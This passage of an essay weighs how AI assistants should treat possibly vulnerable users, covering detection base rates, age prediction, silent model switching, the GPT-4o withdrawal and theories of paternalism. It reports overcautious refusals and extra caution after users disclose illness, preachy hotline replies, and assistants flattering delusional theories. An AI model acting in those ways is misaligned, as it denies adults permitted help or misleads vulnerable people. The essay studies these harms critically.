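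The imaginary detector with 99% specificity would do only slightly better than that 4%, at 5.9%. An assistant has one advantage over Radar, because its users write to it on purpose and expect it to respond. But both could lead people to censor themselves. If people learn that a remark about not sleeping changes how the assistant treats them next month, some will stop making such remarks.

### Facebook's suicide detection

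Facebook began using machine learning in 2017 to find posts by people who might be suicidal. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that the system considered the words of a post, the comments underneath and the time of day. A friend's comment asking where the writer is suggests more urgency than one offering to talk any time.

The first version raised too many false alarms to be useful, since people often say they are dying of boredom or homework. The engineers had trained it on ordinary posts as examples of harmless ones. It improved when they switched to posts that other users had reported and trained reviewers had judged harmless. Similarly, an assistant's detector needs many examples of novelists to distinguish the novelist from the student, because it won't learn the difference from requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

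Reviewers looked at each flagged post, and in serious cases Facebook contacted the local authorities. Fortune (2017) reports more than 100 visits by first responders in a single month. According to Card, there had been over 1,000 by September 2018. That November, Mark Zuckerberg said that around 3,500 people had been reached in the past year (Becker's Hospital Review, *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*). None of these figures shows how many people were in danger, or what a visit was like for someone who wasn't.

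Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced that the system would expand beyond the United States, but not to the EU. The company declined to discuss why. Becker's Hospital Review attributes the EU's exclusion to the GDPR and its consent requirement. That is roughly right, although consent is only one of the exceptions and the regulation did not take effect until May 2018.

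In 2020 Facebook's parent company brought part of the system to Europe. Mosseri (2020) explains in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that the software could now make a post harder to find, or delete it if the software was very confident that it broke the rules. The company could not begin a process that concerned the writer, such as passing the post to a reviewer who might offer help. Europeans who wrote about suicide could therefore have a post deleted without hearing from anyone. In April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator, the company began sending British posts to reviewers as well. It was still negotiating over the EU.

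### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI already profiles ChatGPT users to estimate their age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from how long the account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and what age they have given. If the model predicts a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as violent role-play. When the company isn't confident, it defaults to the restricted version. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may also consider the general topics people discuss, and that the prediction for an account can change over time.

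OpenAI's age-prediction system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, a sensitivity of about 88%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI has not given a matching figure for adults, so suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of them and a tenth of 800 million users are minors. It would then flag 70 million minors and 36 million adults, and about two flags in three would be right. If a system for detecting psychosis had the same error rates, only about one flag in eighty would be right, because the base rate would be 0.07% instead of 10%.

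Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of those affected objected less to the extra step than to giving up more personal information because of a chatbot's mistake. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile.

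The appeal works because people can prove their age, but nobody has a document to show that they aren't manic. A psychiatrist's letter might do, but it would give the company more health data than the original guess did, and most people who are well have no psychiatrist. The user's own word wouldn't be enough either, since someone in a manic episode will often insist that they have never felt better. A wrong guess about mental state would be harder to correct than a wrong guess about age, and also far more common among the people flagged.

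### What happens to users who disclose an illness

A label might also make the assistant worse for the person it is supposed to protect. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 multi-step tasks with tools. Some runs began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Others added one sentence, "I have a mental health condition." The table shows the average score on the harmless version of the tasks, where a higher score means that the model did more of what the user asked:

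| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Most of the drop came from the details about films and travel, which suggests that irrelevant information easily distracted these models. The disclosure lowered scores by another three to six points. Refusals also rose, so part of the loss was probably excess caution. Yildirim describes the effect of disclosure as modest, and it was not always statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 mini scored about 75% whatever it was told. The tasks were also harmless versions of malicious ones, which may have made the models more cautious than a request for an overtime formula would.

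Subject to those cautions, the result suggests that if a company stored a risk label for the woman with schizophrenia and fed it to the model, the label would act much like that extra sentence, except that she would not have written it and might not know it was there. The model would see the label even when she asked for help with a spreadsheet, her taxes or a letter to her landlord.

Other evidence points to a different kind of unequal treatment. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots behaved in more concerning ways with simulated users who had a mental health vulnerability than with control users. The difference depended on what the user wanted. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for instance, generally received fewer concerning replies, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or were planning something risky.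 People in difficulty ask harder questions, so a chatbot has more chances to fail them even if it doesn't know they are ill. In that case, improving its answers to hard questions would help more than labeling users as vulnerable.

### Watching the assistant instead of the user

A company can avoid many of these problems by monitoring its own product's replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, proposes detecting eight kinds of risky reply, such as claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. A lightweight program screens every reply, and a language model checks only those the program selects. On replies that a person had labelled, flags were right 86% of the time on average and caught 76% of the risky replies. In a large public collection of ordinary chats,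 the first stage reduced the language model's workload by 97%.

Checking a chatbot's replies for bad habits should produce a smaller share of false alarms than screening users for psychosis, because the habits are far more common, at least in the conversations that matter. Wrongly flagging a reply also demeans nobody. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm, the flags clustered within conversations, so a system could use a run of them to detect that a conversation was going wrong without judging the user's health.

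The list of eight has a large gap, though. It doesn't include endorsing a delusion or telling users that their ideas are of historic importance, so an assistant could call the student's theory brilliant all night without raising a flag. Akpinar and colleagues offer the list as a starting point, and a longer one could cover grandiose praise. They also want to add up the flags over time. A company that did this for each user would have a record of who has been having intense conversations with a chatbot, which would be similar to a record of who is lonely.

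### Change that shows only over weeks

The student's vulnerability shows in his messages within an hour. An assistant can respond to what he writes, and to how far the conversation has drifted, without keeping anything about him afterwards. Whether this still counts as profiling depends on whether the assistant estimates his condition or only responds to his words.

That approach can't protect the bereaved man. To notice him withdrawing from other people, a system has to compare his evenings this month with last month's. That means evaluating his behaviour from stored data, which is profiling on any reasonable definition. An assistant can therefore respond to some vulnerable users without profiling them, but it needs some memory to notice slow withdrawal, so the useful question is how little memory would be enough.

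An assistant with too little memory would raise many false alarms. Suppose that a widower who is coping well mentions a friend or relative on 40% of evenings, and that the evenings are independent. By chance alone, he will mention no one for a whole week about 3% of the time (0.6^7), and for a whole fortnight only 0.08% of the time (0.6^14). Doubling the memory from one week to two therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of 36. Short retention protects privacy, but the memory has to be long enough to tell a quiet week from a real change. The system wouldn't need to keep his words. A tally of the evenings when he did and didn't mention other people would be enough, and it would reveal much less if it leaked.

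OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations that the company keeps for a limited but unspecified time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, the notes and the accompanying training improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes. The notes do not cover delusions or growing isolation. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

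Users could also choose what the assistant watches for. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets adults name a contact for the company to alert if the user seems at serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT tells the user before a human reviews the conversation, and the contact never sees what the user wrote. A similar setting could let the bereaved man ask for a reminder if he stops mentioning other people. Letting users choose addresses the worst objection to Samaritans Radar, that the people it watched had no say. But most people who turn on such a setting will already know they are at risk, and the student does not know this.

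The memory could also stay on the user's own phone. The program behind the running score of delusional language is small enough that a phone could probably run it. The phone could keep the bereaved man's tally and show him the reminder without the company ever learning that he had received one. His conversations would still pass through the company's servers, where the model runs, so local processing would hide only the conclusion drawn from them. The company also couldn't check how often the reminders were wrong, and a controlling partner may read the user's phone.

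The remaining option is to let the assistant carry facts from one conversation to the next, but no judgements about the person. Some memory is useful because episodes of mania can last for weeks, and the student may open a new chat an hour after the last one. Without it, the assistant would respond to his theory as if it were new. A note that he reported four nights without sleep would be enough to prevent that. He could read the note and correct it if he had been joking, and it would expire after two weeks. If the note read "probably manic" instead, he would have no reported fact to correct and could only dispute the diagnosis.

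## Protection and the freedom of adults

The student hasn't slept for four nights and wants the assistant's help with an email to the whole faculty. The assistant could write the email, add a warning, suggest that he wait until morning, or refuse. He is 22, and the email is legal. Philosophers, judges and disability advocates have long argued about how far anyone may protect an adult from a bad decision, though they mostly had governments, doctors and carers in mind.

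### Four views of protecting adults

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not enough of a reason, although anyone may argue or plead with them. Mill excluded children from this rule, and he thought an official could pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because nobody wants to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should only warn the traveller, unless the traveller is a child, delirious, or too absorbed or excited to think clearly, and the student may well be too excited.

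Mill's principle doesn't strictly rule out a refusal, because a company that won't write the student's email isn't forcing him to do anything. He can write it himself. But Mill feared the pressure of majority opinion as well as the law. If one refusal applies to a billion people and rival assistants refuse the same things, a whole subject may become hard for adults to discuss.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg put more weight on how voluntary a choice is. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he distinguished soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice may not be informed, voluntary or competent, from hard paternalism, which overrides even a clear-headed adult's free choice for their own good. He accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. A soft paternalist may also stop someone briefly to find out whether they mean it. The more dangerous a choice is and the harder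 it is to undo, the more voluntary it must be before Feinberg would rule out interference. Suggesting that the student sleep on his email fits this view well, because he can still send it the next morning.

Doctors face the same problem when a patient refuses treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision does not prove incapacity. People lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. In a 1993 case, a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he'd had a great career in medicine.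 The court found that he understood what he was refusing, and barred the hospital from amputating without his consent.

An assistant can't carry out that test, whereas a doctor can go through the decision with the patient, check what they have understood and ask a colleague. Designers can still learn from the law's burden of proof, under which nobody has to show that they are well before making a decision. A diagnosis of schizophrenia doesn't show that the woman with the spreadsheet is unable to decide to change jobs.

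The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from disability rights. In a 1972 essay, the American advocate Robert Perske argued that services for people with intellectual disabilities had shielded them from the ordinary risks of work, traffic and relationships, and that so much safety was degrading. His concern also applies to AI assistants. People with a psychiatric history have often already had relatives and doctors make decisions for them, and an assistant that becomes guarded when they mention that history is doing the same.

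Under all four views, an assistant could suggest that the student go to bed. The views differ more on how much it may inconvenience the well-rested founder who sends an almost identical message.

### A rule that costs most people little

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed judging such rules by whether they are asymmetrically paternalistic, meaning that they greatly help people who make mistakes and place little or no burden on everyone else. For example, a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales lets buyers cancel if they gave in to a pushy salesman, and takes almost nothing from those who wanted the goods.

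The small cost matters because people differ. As Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, points out, a rule that requires airbags has to apply to all car sales or none, so it will harm many buyers even if it also benefits many. A rule does more good than harm overall if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + Δπ > 0

where p is now the share of people who make the mistake. This is the condition for responding to a screening test with two terms added, the cost of running the rule (I) and the change in firms' profits (Δπ), both of which are zero in the example below. Asymmetric paternalism asks for more than a positive total, because C, the cost to each of the others, also has to be small.

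Suppose that 0.07% of users are vulnerable and that a serious harm to one of them counts as 100,000 units of harm. A two-line caution does 1 unit of harm to each reader, in time and irritation, and spares 2% of vulnerable users the serious harm. Refusing the request does 200 units of harm to each person, because they needed the help, and spares 5% of vulnerable users the serious harm. All of these figures except the 0.07% are invented.

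| | Two-line caution for everyone | Refusal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a typical user (C) | 1 | 200 |
| Net benefit to a vulnerable user (B) | 1,999 | 4,800 |
| p × B | 1.40 | 3.36 |
| (1 − p) × C | 1.00 | 199.86 |
| Total per user | +0.40 | −196.50 |
| Share of vulnerable users needed to break even | 0.05% | 4% |

The caution passes, but the refusal fails badly and would fail even if it protected every vulnerable user, because p × B would rise only to about 70.

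The caution passes only narrowly, though. It fails if everyone has to read it twice for the same benefit, so a company can't justify putting one in every conversation. It would also fail if only 0.022% of users were vulnerable, which OpenAI's figure can't rule out. The share also depends on the request. Far more than 0.07% of the people who ask about stopping an antipsychotic have a serious mental illness. If the share is above 4%, the refusal would pass too, provided that refusing protects them.

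Critics of this kind of paternalism doubt that it will stay mild. Cato Unbound, a journal of debate from a libertarian think tank, warns that the academic articles behind it, including the one by Camerer and colleagues, contain proposals that range from mild to downright intrusive. Cass Sunstein, who helped make "nudges" popular, thinks people may have good reasons to reject one. But in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he also lists scholars who defend coercion, and he thinks George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's co-authors, now seems to be one of them. This gives the critics some support, although Loewenstein may have changed his mind for reasons other than the original rule.

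### The argument for restricting everyone

Someone might accept all this and still want companies to restrict every adult. The argument would run as follows:

1. Some vulnerable users come to severe harm.
2. The assistant contributes to that harm.
3. Restricting what it will do for any adult would prevent much of the harm.
4. The restriction would cost other adults little.
5. Companies should therefore restrict it for everyone.

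Few people deny the first premise, but the severity of a harm has never been enough on its own to justify restricting adults. Mountaineering and heavy drinking kill adults every year, and most countries allow both. A defender of the argument can reply that a climber knows the danger, while someone who is becoming manic doesn't know they are ill. That reply is sound, but it supports soft paternalism, which protects people whose choices may not be voluntary. By itself, it gives no reason to restrict adults who choose voluntarily.

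The evidence only partly supports the second premise. Assistants have endorsed delusions in chat logs, so they probably worsen some, but the evidence that they cause psychosis is weak. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that a research team surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it more.

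The main difficulty for the third premise is that a user who meets a refusal can switch to a rival assistant, or to an open model that no company monitors. A safer model also does not guarantee a better outcome. Ms. A, the patient who looked for her dead brother, relapsed while using a version of ChatGPT that she found much harder to manipulate. Tests of models' replies show that newer models endorse fewer delusions, but no study has yet shown that fewer people end up in hospital as a result.

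The fourth premise is the weakest, and OpenAI's experience since 2025 is the best evidence on it. Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if milder measures would do much worse. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity to consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. It would be odd to hold a company to a lower standard when it restricts people who have capacity.

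### Switching models without telling the user

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute that followed the announcement. Later that month, paying users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages.

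ChatGPT subscribers objected that they had paid to choose a model and could not turn off the switching between models. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that was "basically UI theater". Nield compares the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

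Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduces that the system could switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked.

The charge of secrecy is therefore partly right. OpenAI had announced the system weeks earlier, but it didn't tell people when it switched them, and few would think to ask. The users' complaint about scope is stronger. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI had first described the switching as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley's wording covered any emotional subject, which includes a widow's ordinary grief. Within a month, the scope had widened in the way critics of mild paternalism predict.

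Switching models could still be a good rule by the standard of asymmetric paternalism, because users lose only a particular model's answer, and only for one message. Hiding the switch does more harm, though, because people who discover it stop trusting the menu and wonder what else has changed. A visible notice would have addressed that complaint, but some calm people would then have learned that a program had flagged their message as worrying.

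### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, the model involved in many reported cases of AI-reinforced delusion. Within days of the first protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to claim that OpenAI had violated users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. People seem to have objected to how OpenAI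 made the change as well as to losing the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of committed protesters, not users in general.

The second protest was better organised. A petition drew almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*, and some people accused OpenAI of hypocrisy for claiming to care about mental well-being while leaving so many users distressed. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and said the company had broken its promise to give plenty of notice. OpenAI gave users 15 days, which is short for someone who had talked to the same model every night for a year.

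In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was withdrawing GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't present the withdrawal as protection, so critics who call the decision paternalistic are partly guessing at the motive. They have some grounds, since Wu notes that OpenAI had elsewhere listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o.

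The 0.1% figure also makes the group sound smaller than it was. If it refers to the roughly 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it means about 900,000 people, more than the estimated number who show signs of psychosis or mania. That total also includes users on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the percentage among those who could would be higher. A company that changes its product to protect 0.07% of its users can't dismiss a loss to 0.1% on the grounds that they are few.

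Some of these people may have been in both groups. The bereaved man might have been calmer with GPT-4o, or he might have withdrawn further from his friends. His fondness for it wouldn't show which, because he would miss an agreeable companion either way.

### Whether the newer models lost their empathy

Protesters often described GPT-4o's successors as cold, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that this was part of the reason for the revolt. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and ran each five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10.

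| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was no larger than chance would produce. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, especially in a conversation about self-harm by a minor. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 in the early messages of that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that, under the scoring guide, should come only from professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. So on this test, the newer model was better at recognising danger and no more reluctant to help.

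The claim in the title is stronger than the study can support. Most people who complained were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 models in the app, whereas the study used a small model through the programming interface and instructed all three models to be warm. The empathy scores were also so high that they left little room for a difference. A language model may give the highest score to a reply that a lonely person would find stiff.

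OpenAI responded to the complaints by letting users adjust the tone. They can pick a style such as Friendly and turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down. This respects adults' preferences while affecting almost no one else, and Mill would have had little to object to. Its weakness is that the student using the assistant at four in the morning is the person most likely to turn enthusiasm all the way up.

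### "Treat adults like adults"

Sam Altman set out OpenAI's position in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* on 16 September 2025 (Altman, 2025). He wrote that staff used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" to mean extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For instance, ChatGPT wouldn't flirt by default, but should if an adult asked. It wouldn't flirt with teenagers even if they asked, and for them safety would come before both freedom and privacy.

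The phrase resembles Mill's principle but protects less freedom. Mill allowed force only to prevent harm to others, whereas "without causing harm" can include harm to the user. The company is still left to decide which adult choices are too dangerous to assist, which is the point in dispute.

Altman went further in a post on X on 14 October. He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without them. The company would now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (eWeek, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*), and from December, adults who had verified their age would be able to generate erotica. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, asked whether ChatGPT could stay safe after that.

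Outsiders had little way to check whether relaxing the rules was safe. Two weeks after the post, OpenAI published its weekly estimates and reported large reductions in poor replies. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites the view of Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies tend to publish information that suggests they have the problem under control.

The strongest resistance came from people close to the company, including some staff and investors. Its own advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard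 to filter out. The Decoder counts 100 million minors among ChatGPT's weekly users. At the error rate already reported for age prediction, about 12 million of them would have had access to adult mode.

OpenAI postponed the feature twice. In March 2026 it said that it had higher priorities but added, "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, this time saying that it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before it decided, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that the feature had no launch date.

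The shelved feature was one application of the principle, and OpenAI still separates adults from minors. On 18 August 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a stricter version for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. For adults, *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a balance of safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults because they are profitable. He has a good point about some of them. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user, and most adults would lose very little if that rule applied to them too. People who enjoy romantic role-play would lose more, though a company could let them ask for it. Tighter limits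 on violence and self-harm are different, because they would affect adults who write crime novels or want to talk about their own past.

### What over-caution costs

Companies concede that over-caution is a problem. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". The developers of the social chatbot that refused too many harmless requests had to correct the same fault. Neither company has published an estimate of how those refusals affected users. Someone who wanted a recipe rewritten loses only a minute, but someone who had finally worked up the nerve to describe an assault may not try again after being refused.

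A hotline message can also feel like a dismissal, particularly if it replaces an answer. The person may have already called the hotline, or may be afraid of who will come to their door if they call. If they mentioned suicidal thoughts from years ago to explain something else, they can tell from the message that the assistant missed the point. It is hard to know how often this happens, because users who close the app seldom explain why, and a company that counts hotline messages as successes will count these too.

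Some users get help from the chatbot itself. One person in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another that it brought comfort in low moods. But the people who posted about GPT-4o were self-selected, as were the 19 people who shared their logs because a chatbot had hurt them, and neither group can show what would have happened without a chatbot.

Even so, a small loss of help can cancel out a safeguard's benefit. In the earlier calculation, refusal spared 5% of vulnerable users a serious harm. If it also denied another 5% the support that would have got them through an equally serious crisis, the benefit would disappear and only the drawbacks of refusal would remain. Nobody has measured either percentage for a real assistant, so it is too early to be confident either way.

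### Four hard requests

A woman tells an assistant that a presence filled the room and spoke to her while she was praying, and she asks what it could mean. Psychiatrists don't normally count a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's religion or culture, and millions of healthy people report experiences like hers. No view of paternalism gives the assistant a reason to interfere, because she hasn't proposed to do anything. It can ask what the voice said and discuss how her own and other traditions have understood such experiences, without confirming that God has chosen her or hinting that she is ill. If she adds that she hasn't slept since Tuesday and is giving away her savings tonight, Feinberg's brief delay makes sense because she is now about to act on a decision. The assistant can urge her to wait a few days and talk to someone who knows her.

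A retired electrician has a theory that gravity is a form of magnetism and asks an AI assistant whether it is right. Telling him that it contradicts well-tested measurements does not restrict his freedom, because he can still ignore the answer, publish the theory or work on it for another ten years. Finding the mistake in his equations also shows him more respect than calling the theory revolutionary. Much of the protection that people like Allan Brooks needed was honest correction of this kind.

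The harder case is an electrician who says he knows the theory is probably wrong and wants to enjoy it for an evening without criticism. Mill would let him. A soft paternalist would too, as long as the electrician still seems to know it is a game. The assistant could play along with the theory but answer truthfully if he asks whether he should tell his wife that he has solved physics.

The woman with schizophrenia, who has been well for six years, wants to stop her antipsychotic because it makes her tired and heavy. A simple rule does the most damage in her case. In England she can generally refuse the medicine while she has capacity, although separate mental health law lets doctors treat some detained patients against their will. She has to understand and weigh the risks to exercise that right, and an assistant that refuses to discuss them makes this harder. The calculation in which refusal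 broke even at 4% vulnerable users assumed that refusing helps. The share among those who ask is surely higher, but if she stops abruptly that evening without advice, the refusal will have hurt her.

She needs to hear that stopping raises the risk of relapse, that stopping suddenly is more dangerous than reducing the dose slowly under a doctor's supervision, and that a different drug or dose might relieve the tiredness. The assistant can help her write down what to tell her psychiatrist. Perske would insist that the decision remains hers even if it is a bad one. Feinberg would want to know whether a relapse has already begun, since some people stop their medication because they no longer believe they were ever ill. If she says that the pills block messages meant for her, the assistant shouldn't help her plan to stop and should encourage her to contact her psychiatric team that day.

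The novelist now wants her narrator to take his own life in the last chapter. Altman used almost this example when he said that by default ChatGPT shouldn't give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. The two rules fit together fairly well. A scene can convey the narrator's despair, and what his sister finds in the kitchen the next morning, without a usable description of the method. Most novelists would lose little by leaving that out, and the omission could matter a great deal to someone who is only pretending to write fiction, so it comes close to asymmetric paternalism. Refusing the whole scene would not, because it would take away a subject that novelists have always written about. But if the age-prediction system classifies her as 17, ChatGPT will refuse the scene until she proves that she is an adult.

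## Safeguards for everyone and safeguards for the few

A universal safeguard applies to every user, with no judgement about who needs it. For example, ChatGPT might leave usable methods out of everyone's fiction, including the novelist's last chapter. A targeted safeguard applies only to users or conversations that a system has flagged, as it would if ChatGPT refused the whole scene because it took the novelist for a teenager. Public health has faced the same choice between universal and targeted protections for decades.

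### Two ways to prevent harm

In the 1980s the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two strategies for preventing disease. A high-risk strategy finds the people most likely to fall ill and treats them, such as by prescribing tablets for very high blood pressure. A population strategy lowers everybody's risk a little, such as by reducing the salt in bread. Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In figures he used, mothers under 30 each had a very small chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

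The drawback is that a policy may greatly benefit a population but do little for each person in it, as John explains in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*. Rose called this the prevention paradox. For example, someone who eats less salt for thirty years will probably never know whether it helped.

AI-reinforced delusion may follow Rose's pattern, since most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis had no earlier episode that would have marked them as high-risk. Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) reports that researchers there want regulators to treat chatbot behaviour as a public health issue.

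Hospitals adopted a population strategy during the AIDS epidemic. Staff could not tell which patients carried HIV, so American health authorities told them to treat everyone's blood as infectious. These "universal precautions" protect staff from undiagnosed infections without singling out patients who have HIV. Trauma-informed care extends the idea to behaviour. A nurse explains each step of an examination and asks before touching any patient, because some patients have been assaulted and few will mention it. Hospitals can easily wear gloves and show courtesy with every patient, but they don't put every patient in isolation.

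### When each strategy wins

Let b be the base rate, B the average benefit of a safeguard to a vulnerable user, and C its cost to each other user. A detector has sensitivity s and specificity t. The net benefit per user is

for everyone: b × B − (1 − b) × C

for flagged users only: s × b × B − (1 − t) × (1 − b) × C

Subtracting one from the other shows that protecting everyone is better when

(1 − s) × b × B > t × (1 − b) × C

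The left side is the benefit to vulnerable users whom the detector would miss. The right side is the cost to well users whom it would have left alone. Suppose that a safeguard spares each vulnerable user 2,000 units of harm on average:

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Give it to everyone if it costs less than | Give it to flagged users if it costs up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 90% | 99% | 0.14 | 126 |
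| 0.07% | 50% | 99% | 0.71 | 70 |
| 0.07% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.14 | 1,261 |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 22 | 20,000 |

If a safeguard's burden is above the figure in the last column, the company should neither give it to everyone nor target it. Raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% lets a company use a targeted safeguard that is ten times as burdensome. It hardly changes which safeguards everyone should get, because that depends on how many vulnerable users the detector misses.

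The bottom row might describe people who ask about stopping an antipsychotic. When the base rate is that high, the assistant should give even a fairly tiresome caution to everybody who asks, and it doesn't need to work out who is ill. A company can also apply a safeguard to a whole group. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced rules for all users aged 13 to 17, regardless of how fragile they are.

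The formula leaves out a drawback of detectors, which have to examine everyone's conversations, including those of people they never flag. This is a further reason to prefer universal safeguards when the totals are close. Some safeguards also have no drawback to weigh. If flattery also misleads people who are well, reducing it benefits them too, and the prevention paradox no longer applies.

### The developers' written rules

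OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version organises the company's guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both of these values apply to the student's email.

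A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person intends. That should help it distinguish the novelist from someone who is frightened of a kettle. It can also lead the model to draw more conclusions about its users, which creates privacy problems.

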